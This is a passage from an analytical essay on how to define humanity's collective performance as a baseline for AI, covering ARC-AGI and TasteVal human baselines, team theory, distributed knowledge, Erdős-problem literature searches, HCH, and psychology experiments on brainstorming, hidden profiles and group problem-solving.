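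Pooling attempts changed the score much more for computer programs. The technical report *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a 2020 contest on the same puzzles in which the best entry scored 20%, but the entries together solved 49%, counting every puzzle that at least one of them solved. Most of the successful programs used brute force to search through huge numbers of possible rules, but they evidently searched different sets of rules. The best single systems still scored around 34% in early 2024, and none passed the pooled score from 2020 until later that year, when one reached 55.5%. The organisers took the 49% as a sign that nearly half the puzzles were vulnerable to brute force, and designed the second version to resist it.

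The leaderboard for the second version, ARC-AGI-2, lists a "human panel" at 100%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had 407 people work alone on a large pool of candidate puzzles. On average, nine or ten people tried each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web page that accompanies the technical report, explains that at least two people had to solve a puzzle in two guesses or fewer for it to be included. The foundation excluded the rest as too hard. The 100% is a result of this rule, not any person's score, and would be the same whether the average person solved 90% of the puzzles or 30%.

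A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve still had a fair chance of being included, because if ten people try it, at least two will succeed 26% of the time.

Individuals did much worse than the panel, but how much worse depends on which puzzles one counts. ARC Prize has given the average human score as 60%. *ARC-AGI-2* reports a similar 62% success rate across all attempts during testing, including attempts at puzzles that did not make it into the benchmark. The success rate on the final set was 75%, but that set apparently includes many easy puzzles meant for training. The leaderboard ranks most models on 120 harder puzzles. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of these, which is 48% if ten people tried each puzzle and 53% if nine did.

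These averages probably understate what the participants could have done. People had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they had reason to skip puzzles that looked difficult. *ARC-AGI-2* counts looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, so anyone who skipped a puzzle after that counted as having failed it.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. That is nearly twice the average person's score on the harder puzzles but below the human panel's 100%, which an AI can at most tie. Calling the system "still below the human level" would be misleading, because it outperforms nearly everyone who took the test.

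### The best of how many?

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with a human baseline. At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why ARC Prize switched to the median player. In at least one game, players could not tell at the start which way was shortest, so a player who made an unlucky first choice could not match one who had guessed well.

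The second-best result also depends on how many people play. With ten players per game, it shows roughly what a good player can do on a good day. With a thousand, it would be close to the theoretical minimum number of actions on many levels, without anyone getting better at the game. The median stays about the same however many people play.

Even the new baseline is somewhat above the typical person's performance, because it is the median among players who finished the level. In the game bp35, only two of 14 people got to the end, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two alone.

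ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With that lead, it presumably would have beaten the second-best player on many levels too. ARC Prize switched the baseline from the second-best player to the median and also changed the scoring cap, which together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The choice of baseline could matter more for a system that performs close to the level of a good human player.

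*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a higher bar by using the best expert attempt at each problem as the human baseline. It gives AI models and people eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data for a language model. The contestant designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI program writes and runs all the code. This separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Each contestant can use one H100, a common AI chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each problem.

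Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning roughly that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few problems (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37).

The baseline is a version of the best expert, chosen separately for each problem from only about three attempts. On a bell curve, the best of three attempts averages less than one standard deviation above the mean, while the best of a thousand averages more than three. If every qualified researcher in the world had tried these problems, the human baseline would probably have been well above what 24 people achieved. A 2.3-fold lead over the best of three therefore doesn't establish a lead over the best expert alive.

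The comparison also favours the humans because their score is the best of several attempts, while the AI's is an average over six runs per problem. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the cost of one expert attempt would have paid for 32 runs. Anyone making a comparison has to decide separately what conditions the AI gets, including whether it gets those extra tries.

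Whoever picks the best attempt has to separate skill from luck. In TasteVal, contestants could see a model's score on one set of data, but their final score came from a hidden set. Someone who tries fifty small changes and keeps the one with the highest score will often have kept a lucky one. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, early on, the strongest human contestants measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

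TasteVal also gives some evidence of shared blind spots. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 AI-submitted solutions by originality. Most followed existing recipes or combined published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions or about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful AI runs. The coverage formula makes many attempts look powerful because it assigns each one some chance of success. If nobody is inclined to try a certain idea, every *p*ᵢ for a problem that requires it is zero, so coverage is zero even with eight billion people.

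### Musk's forecast and the sum of human brains

Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). The article's headline omits "sum", which makes the forecast a different and probably easier one. In March 2024, Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, so his 2026 forecast is about two years later.

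Nobody knows how to add up intelligence. One person with an IQ of 160 is not equivalent to two people with an IQ of 80. The closest thing to a literal sum is the total computation that human brains do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain, given the right software. Eight billion brains then come to 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on this estimate humanity's computation is equivalent to that of about eight billion H100s.

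At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, or about 0.2% of the human total. It also found that this capacity was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, the chips would catch up after nine more doublings, in the spring of 2031, which is close to Musk's date.

The agreement shouldn't count for much. Carlsmith's central range for the brain ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. AI chips would overtake humanity in 2027 using the lowest figure and in 2035 using the highest. The calculation also assumes that chip production can keep growing at the same pace for five more years, despite limits on factories, electricity and money.

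Even an exact total would be little help in predicting which problems get solved. In 2026, AI pulled far ahead of unaided people at solving open problems in mathematics, although a comparison of totals would have put it far behind. At Epoch's growth rate, the world's AI chips would still have had less than 1% of the computing power of humanity's brains in December, and most of them were used for work other than mathematics.

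Most human brains weren't doing mathematics either. They used their operations for seeing, walking, talking and other work, all of which counts toward the 8 × 10²⁴. The total also doesn't depend on what people know or whether they share it. Eight billion people who had never learned algebra would have the same total as today's population, but they wouldn't solve any open problems in mathematics.

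## What would perfect coordination add, and how perfect can it be?

Under the ideal-coordination reading, everyone wants the same result, tells the others whatever helps and does the work that suits them best. These assumptions add a lot to humanity's score on some tasks and almost nothing on others. They also need limits, because a definition that makes communication too easy no longer describes anything like people.

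### A team with one goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a mathematical theory of groups with shared goals in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. They have no reason to cheat or compete, because they all receive the same payoff. They can still get poor results, because each acts on only part of the relevant information.

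Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, treats coordination as a problem of choosing rules in advance. Each team member follows a rule that covers anything they might observe, and the best set of rules gives the team the highest expected payoff. In a small version of his example, two people manage the parts for a bicycle workshop. One has frames and the other has pairs of wheels. Each morning, each has either two or ten in stock, with equal probability, and doesn't know how many the other has. A finished bicycle sells for £100. A spare frame or pair of wheels sells for £30, but is worth nothing if it has been sent to the workbench and there is no matching part.

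If the two can't talk, their best rule is to send two parts each to the bench every day and sell the rest. They make two bicycles and sell eight spare parts on average, for £440 a day. If they can talk, they send ten each whenever both have ten, and their average income rises to £520. In general, the value of communication is

*V* = Ω(pooled) − Ω(private)

where Ω is the expected payoff when the team uses the best rules for the information its members have. Here *V* is £80 a day. It can't be negative as long as talking costs nothing, since people can ignore what they hear. If a phone call cost £100, the two would do better not to talk.

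For some tasks, a very small amount of communication achieves nearly as much as complete communication. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) studies a team in which one manager divides a scarce resource among many enterprises. In the simplest exchange, the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it wants. The gain from this exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of enterprises, but complete communication never adds more than a fixed amount. If the exchange gains £1 per enterprise and complete communication adds at most £1 in total, complete communication increases the gain by at most 10% for ten enterprises and 0.0001% for a million. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) similarly finds that extra communication among the managers of a large team has approximately no value.

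These results suggest that a world with working markets may already be close to ideal coordination, provided that each enterprise's circumstances are independent of the others', so that surprises average out and nobody needs to know about any particular colleague. That assumption is reasonable for dividing up steel or electricity, but often not for research, where one person's result may be useless until it reaches the one other person who can build on it.

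Real people also don't share a single payoff. The standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that team members have no conflicts of interest, but *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) addresses it. Groves and Radner mention his finding that self-interested managers would follow the team's rules if each enterprise's profit were suitably defined. The prices would have to depend on the quantity each manager received, as with a bulk discount. Ordinary selfish people can therefore get some of the gain from shared goals through better institutions, so the ideal-coordination reading doesn't have to assume that everyone becomes selfless.

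Even a perfectly loyal team may be unable to find its best rules. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. A definition of ideal coordination should specify whether people start with the best plan or have to work it out. It seems fairer to make them work it out, since an AI team would also have to plan.

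### What a group knows and no member knows

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe information that is spread across a group. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define several senses in which a group *G* can know a fact φ. Two of them matter most here:

- **Someone knows φ**, written *S*φ, if at least one member of *G* knows it.
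- ***G* has distributed knowledge of φ**, written *D*φ, if a person who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.

Suppose Ana knows that the bridge is closed, and Ben knows that if the bridge is closed, the ambulance will take the coast road. Neither knows which way the ambulance will go, but together they have distributed knowledge that it will take the coast road. If they answer separately, neither will be right except by luck. Ana has to tell Ben about the bridge, or Ben has to ask.

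Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step from distributed knowledge to somebody knowing the fact. Fact discovery is the main thing communication adds to the separate-attempts reading. In the pub quiz, it accounted for the two questions answered by the united room but not on any single sheet.

But distributed knowledge is too high a bar for real people. In the standard formal model, everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know. That would mean anyone in 1950 who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics already knew Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles proved only in the 1990s. People need time to work out what follows from their knowledge, and for hard problems this takes much longer than sharing the facts. Under the ideal-coordination reading, people should therefore have access to each other's knowledge but still have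 to do the reasoning.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a real case of distributed knowledge in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers in the cold. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson read both sets of papers and suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

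DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested fish oil against olive oil in 32 patients. After six weeks, the typical patient on fish oil could stay in the cold for 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 at the start. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease. Of those, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial was small, but it showed that the connection was worth testing.

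*Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) lists six more connections of this kind. One was between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and more than a dozen research groups later published supporting evidence. The paper notes that somebody may have noticed these connections earlier and never written them down, since Swanson and Smalheiser could only check whether they were in print.

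They also point out that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of papers. The medical database they searched had eight million records, which makes 32 trillion pairs. If eight billion people split the pairs evenly and spent a minute on each, they would finish in about 67 hours. But most people couldn't judge whether two medical papers fit together. A million qualified people would each need more than 250 years of full-time work.

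A computer can shorten the list of candidates, but somebody still has to pick the right one. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that searched the medical literature for everything indirectly linked to Raynaud's and ranked the results by number of links. Fish oil came 1,025th, so a researcher who worked down the list and spent a week on each candidate would have taken almost twenty years to reach it. Pooling the literature made the discovery possible, but Swanson's judgement about what to look at probably mattered at least as much.

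### Published answers that nobody could find

Often one person knows the whole answer to a question, but the people who want it don't know that someone has it. Feng and colleagues report that "open" on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of these problems.

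*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why people had missed some of them. Problem 339 came from a hundred-page paper that about 700 later papers cite, any of which might have contained the answer. A 1961 paper solved problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems, but most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. A 1984 paper covered problem 515 by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős.

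Sometimes even the person with the answer doesn't know that anyone wants it. Feng and colleagues found the solution to problem 1089 in an offhand remark from 1981, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine reports that two mathematicians announced an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

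A partial answer to problem 750 is closer to the example of Ana and Ben. Erdős had asked whether certain networks always contain a set of nearly half the points with no two connected. Three mathematicians had shown in a paper that nearly all the points could be split into two sets, with no connections inside either one. The larger of these is the set Erdős asked for. GPT-5 found the paper and took this extra step.

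Specialists miss results in their own field too. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. They got GPT-5 to prove half the answer and worked out the other half themselves. Then they learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier.

Perfect sharing of known answers would still have left most of the Erdős problems unsolved. Feng and colleagues searched 700 of them and found only eight with published solutions. Their search surely missed some, and people had found others in the two months before it. But the low count suggests that most of the problems needed new work more than better communication.

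An enzyme system that Claude found may be an example of knowledge that existed but was private. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of the system, which lies next to an array of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 AI agents searched a large DNA database, and that nobody at Anthropic knew what the system does.

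*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic had already said it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

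If Mestre is right about the overlap, the Copenhagen team knew of the system before Claude found it. Claude would then have beaten humanity's published record but only tied with a perfectly coordinated humanity, because a team with no rivals and no need for credit would have told everyone at once. This would be true even if Claude had no help from the Copenhagen work.

### How fast can eight billion people talk?

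In the ideal-coordination reading, free communication means that nobody keeps secrets or has to pay for access. People still have to speak, listen, read and think at human speed.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019) and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. The rate is similar across languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, across tasks as different as typing and playing video games. The lower figure accounts for how predictable most words are from context.

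Like judging their answers, listening to eight billion people for a minute each would take one person about 15,200 years. Someone who spent an entire forty-year career listening, at 39 bits a second, would take in about 11 billion bits, or 1.4 bits per living person, which is little more than a yes or a no from each.

People could divide the listening among themselves. Suppose everyone speaks for one minute to a listener who hears ten people, and each listener then gives a one-minute summary to someone who hears ten summaries. Ten levels of this would cover ten billion people, which is more than the world's population. At ten minutes per level, the last summary would be ready in under two hours, plus time to think. But each summary leaves out nine tenths of what the listener heard, so the person at the top learns almost nothing of what people said at the bottom.

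Whether that matters depends on the question. The tree can count votes, add up quantities or find the highest bid without losing anything important. If one person has a proof that a computer can verify, each listener can recognise it and pass on where to find it. But the tree would probably not combine Ana's fact about the bridge with Ben's fact about the ambulance. Unless Ana and Ben happened to start near each other, both facts would have to survive many rounds of summarising before anyone heard them together, and nobody along the way would know that either was important.

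Sending a question to everyone usually works better than gathering everyone's knowledge in one place. Ben can ask everyone whether the bridge is closed, and only the people who know need to answer. Bloom's website has worked roughly like this since he added comments in August 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support, posted progress on one problem there that November. Terence Tao thought he had found a flaw, and van Doorn convinced him within a few exchanges that the argument was right. Neither had needed to know in advance that the other could help.

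After GPT-5's finds, Bloom, Tao and others also began to post searches that found nothing, so that people could tell which problems probably needed new work. Institutions like these get much closer to ideal coordination than any attempt to tell everyone everything. They help less when nobody knows what to ask, as with a doctor treating Raynaud's in 1985, who had no particular reason to ask about fish oil.

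Halpern and Moses prove a stricter limit for anything that people must do at exactly the same moment. For example, suppose two army divisions on separate hills will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general sends a time for the attack but doesn't know whether the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether *that* arrived, and no number of further messages can make both generals certain that the other will attack. Very few intellectual tasks need simultaneous action. Mathematicians, for example, can build on a theorem without being certain that their colleagues all know that everyone has read it.

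### Real people or one merged mind?

Let *F* be the set of arrangements that real people could carry out within the limits of human speech, memory and attention. In the notation used earlier, the ideal-coordination bar for task *x* is the highest value of *H*(*x*, *c*) over all arrangements *c* in *F*. The word "hypothetically" in the Google DeepMind definition of superintelligence leaves open which arrangements *F* includes.

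A looser definition might let people absorb each other's memories instantly, so that one mind holds all human knowledge. That mind would see the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's as easily as anyone connects two things they read this morning. It would surely outperform real people at many tasks, but it would have none of the limits that make human groups hard to organise, and nobody has observed anything like it. An AI that lost to it would have lost to another hypothetical superintelligence, so the result would tell us little about how the AI compares with humans.

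One formal proposal falls between the two. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", to specify what a helpful AI should aim to compute. A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves. Each copy can do the same, without limit. If every copy asked ten questions and the process ran ten levels deep, it would need about 11 billion copies, somewhat more than the number of people alive.

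HCH assumes away several of the problems of coordination. The copies share the same goals and can understand each other's notes. They also all know the same things, so the group starts with no private facts to pool, and any gain has to come from dividing the work. HCH could therefore do worse than a well-organised humanity, because eleven billion copies of a physicist have the same blind spots and all know little about subjects outside physics, such as fish oil. With unlimited copies, it could also do far better than humanity, because it could check every possible proof up to any chosen length by assigning one copy to each, though this would need more copies than there are atoms in the universe.

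The main objection to HCH is that some thinking may not divide into pieces. Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that a crowd of people who each see a small part of a hard problem may lack the understanding that one person builds up over years. Someone who has worked on a problem for a long time often has a sense of which approaches will fail but can't explain it in a note to a stranger. A defender can reply that each copy could have a month or a year instead of an hour. That weakens the objection but gives up part of the idea, since individual copies then do much of the thinking alone. How much this lowers humanity's bar probably varies a lot between fields.

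Ought, a nonprofit research group, tested how well people can work this way. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), each participant saw one step of a short argument for a claim about a film review, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. Together they could distinguish some good arguments from bad ones, because arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought described the method as brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

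Errors like these can accumulate quickly. If people judge each step correctly 90% of the time, they get a chain of ten steps entirely right only 35% of the time. If three people judge each step and the majority decides, the figure rises to 75%, as long as their errors are independent. A large population has enough people to check work this way, but majority voting can't correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares.

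Ought's results are only weak evidence about what humanity could achieve, because its participants saw much less context than a good organisation would give them and had little time to learn the method. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that enough small, separate judgements can replace understanding.

### In what sense "can" humanity do it?

The ideal-coordination reading is about what people could do, and "could" has several meanings. The logician Marc Pauly gave one of the most permissive in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). In his coalition logic, a group can bring about an outcome if some combination of its members' actions guarantees it whatever outsiders do, even if nobody in the group knows which combination that is.

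In Pauly's sense of "can", a stranger can open a locked safe with a six-digit code on the first try, because one of the million codes works and nothing prevents the stranger from entering it. In the same sense, humanity can write out a proof of any theorem this afternoon if a proof short enough to type exists, because people only have to press the right keys. A benchmark based on this meaning would give humanity credit for every answer that exists.

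People can open the safe without knowing the code if they are well organised. If a million people each have a copy of the same safe and each tries a different code, one of them is certain to open it. They only need a list that tells each person which code to try. But to find a long proof, they would have to understand the problem, because even eight billion people could try only a negligible fraction of the possible texts.

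Philosophers have mostly used stricter accounts, because they want to know when it is fair to say that a group *ought* to do something. Holly Lawford-Smith's *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012) ties a group's ability to what its members can do and how likely they are to succeed if they try, so it isn't enough that some combination of actions would work. Felix Pinkert's *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014) distinguishes what a loose collection of people can do immediately from what they can do only after organising themselves.

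Pinkert's distinction fits the Covid vaccines well. Drug companies and regulators could not have delivered a vaccine in under a year working as they did in 2019, but they could once governments helped reorganise the work. Ideal coordination is much further from the present than that reorganisation was, because billions of people would have to adopt a common goal, and nobody can make that decision for them.

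The distinction also affects the sceptic's argument that the right expert could easily have solved the Erdős problems that DeepMind's agent answered. That fairly describes the expert's ability, and under ideal coordination humanity would get credit for it. But mathematicians as a group could have used that ability only if they could identify the expert and that person was willing to spend an afternoon on the problem.

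## How far apart are the readings when real groups are tested?

Nobody can run an experiment on eight billion people, but psychologists have compared small-scale versions of the three readings since the 1950s, mostly with groups of three to six. In his book *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner put the problem as an equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

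A group's potential productivity is the best result its members could get from their skills and knowledge by working together. Process loss is how far they fall short of that because they coordinate badly or don't try hard enough. Potential productivity corresponds to the ideal-coordination reading, and actual productivity, which is what the group achieves after process loss, corresponds to the as-organised reading. The separate-attempts reading corresponds to what experimenters call a nominal group, in which people work alone and the experimenters pool their results afterwards.

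A nominal group, meaning the same number of people working separately, is harder to beat than a single person. AI Impacts lists a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. But by the coverage formula, if four people work separately and each has a 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 59% of the time. A real group that solved it half the time would do far better than an individual but worse than the same four people working separately.

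Experiments rarely measure the whole process loss, because nobody knows a group's full potential. If *P* is potential productivity, *A* is actual productivity and *N* is the nominal group's result, then

*P* − *A* = (*P* − *N*) + (*N* − *A*)

and a typical experiment measures only the last bracket. If a real group has 50 ideas and a nominal group has 100, the process loss is at least 50, since the real group's members could have worked apart too. If the real group has more ideas than the nominal group, its potential must be at least as high as its actual result, but the experiment can't tell us how much higher.

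### Brainstorming

Alex Osborn argued for group brainstorming in 1957, claiming that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes the first test of this claim, which Taylor, Berry and Block published in 1958. Twelve groups of four men brainstormed together, and 48 other men worked on the same problems alone. The researchers sorted the 48 into twelve nominal groups of four and counted any repeated idea only once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

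In 18 of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list, nominal groups did better than real groups. The other four, all of which used pairs, found no difference. The result doesn't seem to be limited to students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the company now called 3M. Both samples also produced more ideas working apart than in groups of four.

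Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. People in a group might leave the work to others, fear what the others will think, or lose ideas while they wait for a turn to speak. The first two explanations mattered somewhat. For example, students who brainstormed alone averaged about 47 ideas when nobody was judging them, and about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to assess them. But when the experimenters varied these pressures in both real and nominal groups, the nominal groups still had about twice as many ideas as the real ones.

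The last experiment tested the effect of having to wait to speak. Students had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Groups of four around a table averaged 56 ideas, and nominal groups of four averaged 106. Other students sat in separate rooms, each with a display of lights that showed when someone else in their group was talking. Those who had to stay silent until the lights were off averaged 38 ideas per group if they could hear the others and 46 if they couldn't. Those who could ignore the lights averaged 103. Having to wait cut the number of ideas by more than half, even for people who couldn't hear the others.

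Each of these averages comes from only three groups, so the differences between 38, 46 and 56 could easily be due to chance. The gap between waiting and not waiting is much too large to be due to chance. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis that tested 171 students in groups of three, also found that groups had more ideas when their members blocked each other less.

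The students had time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session around the table. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait to speak, so they don't develop new ones. If so, groups could avoid most of the loss by having everyone write ideas down. An ideally coordinated group would presumably do this, then share the lists and score at least as high as the nominal group.

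### Letters, numbers and survival on the Moon

Groups have done much better on some logic puzzles. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), a study led by Patrick Laughlin, each of the letters A to J stood for a different digit from 0 to 9. Solvers tried to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters, then guessed what one or more letters stood for and learned whether they were right.

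It helps a lot to ask for the sum of all ten letters, which must be 45, because the answer reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. Groups of three, four and five asked more complex questions and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. This is a stricter test than beating the average individual.

Groups needed three people to do better than people working separately. Scientific American reported that pairs did only as well as two people working separately, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

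Groups don't always have this large an advantage on puzzles. An earlier study, *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), asked four-person groups and sets of four individuals to discover hidden rules. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at avoiding implausible rules, but only the second best at finding correct ones.

How a group settles on its answer can also determine whether it beats its best member. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014) tested 333 students, who imagined being stranded on the Moon and ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. On average, groups that had learned from an analogy to identify their best member and follow that person scored about three points better than that member, while groups in two comparison conditions scored between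 one and three points worse than their best member. Scores varied widely within every condition, so many groups went against the pattern.

### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether people who talk freely will pool what they know. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. When every student had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student had read only part of it, but the group together still had all of it, about 18% did.

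Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Suppose candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has four. Three voters all know B's four strengths, but A's six are divided among them, two each. All three would vote for B, even though their combined knowledge shows that A is better. Separate attempts all fail here, and so does a discussion in which people mainly compare opinions.

People in groups tend to discuss what they all already know, partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. In a group of four, if each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Adding more people who know the common facts raises the first figure but not the second.

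A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. It made no difference whether members talked face to face or through computers.

The fully informed groups are the closest thing in this literature to a measure of potential productivity. Compared with them, the process loss in the 1985 experiment was about 65 percentage points. That is probably far more than the loss in an ordinary meeting, because the experimenters distributed the facts so that everyone would start with the wrong opinion. Real information is often distributed in less misleading ways. But the case of fish oil and Raynaud's disease shows that scattered facts can also go unconnected for years outside the laboratory.

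### Constant contact and contact with breaks

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied only how often people saw each other's work. Each player in a group of three looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Players had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each, and after every round they saw how long their route was. In some groups players never saw each other's routes, in some they saw the others' latest routes every round, and in the rest they saw them only every third round.

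| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |

Players in constant contact copied good routes from each other and then stopped looking for better ones. They matched all but two or three of the shortest route's 25 legs in 18.5% of rounds, but improved on such a route only 2.9% of the time. Players with intermittent contact got that close in 10.6% of rounds but improved 8.9% of the time.

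Breaks from seeing one another's routes helped even the players who were ahead. They improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes again, although those routes were worse than their own. A worse route can contain a good stretch that the leader has missed, and there are fewer such stretches to find when everyone has been copying everyone else.

The results are different for the average route than for the best one. Without contact, the average route exceeded the shortest possible distance by roughly 40% more than with intermittent contact. Constant contact gave averages as good as intermittent contact did. If a company needs one good route for a single lorry, only the best route matters, so three people who never speak are a better choice than three in constant contact, but contact is better if each of the three has to drive their own route.

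In this experiment, the separate-attempts score lies between the scores of two real groups that differ only in how often their members saw each other's work. The 15-point gap between intermittent and constant contact is statistically significant, which is good evidence that constant contact hurts the best result. The four-point gap between intermittent contact and none is not significant, so the evidence that intermittent contact is better than none comes mainly from the average routes.

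Bernstein and colleagues also ran trials in which players could reload their own best route with one click. Players with this button tried 20–29% fewer different routes, and the three kinds of group then found the shortest route almost equally often, in 38% to 39% of trials. The button removed most of the difference between the groups, which is a little worrying for anyone who wants a stable ranking of the readings.

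### Harder problems and faster groups

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, instead varied the difficulty of the task. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student liked some rooms more than others, and participants tried to maximize total satisfaction without breaking rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

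Everyone first worked alone. The researchers then assigned 828 people to work either alone or in groups of three, whose members could chat by text and move students at the same time. They got usable results from 196 groups and 234 individuals. Each group or individual did five tasks of differing complexity in random order, with up to ten minutes for each.

Each nominal group consisted of three individuals, one of whom was picked as the best based on the first round, not on the results being compared. This makes the test more realistic than most, because a manager can look up who did well last month but can't know who will do best today.

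On quality, the real groups scored about an eighth of a standard deviation above a randomly chosen individual and slightly less than a tenth below the highest-scoring individual. They were slower than the fastest individual on simple tasks but just as fast on the most complex one. The researchers also measured efficiency by dividing each score by the time taken. Groups were considerably less efficient than the best individuals on simple tasks, but more efficient than all of them on the most complex task.

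According to the time records, groups always found a first solution sooner than individuals did, but they always spent longer searching after they had found their best solution, and longer agreeing to submit. These delays were about the same for easy and hard problems. The benefit of working in a group came mostly from reaching the best solution sooner, and it grew with complexity until it outweighed the delays.

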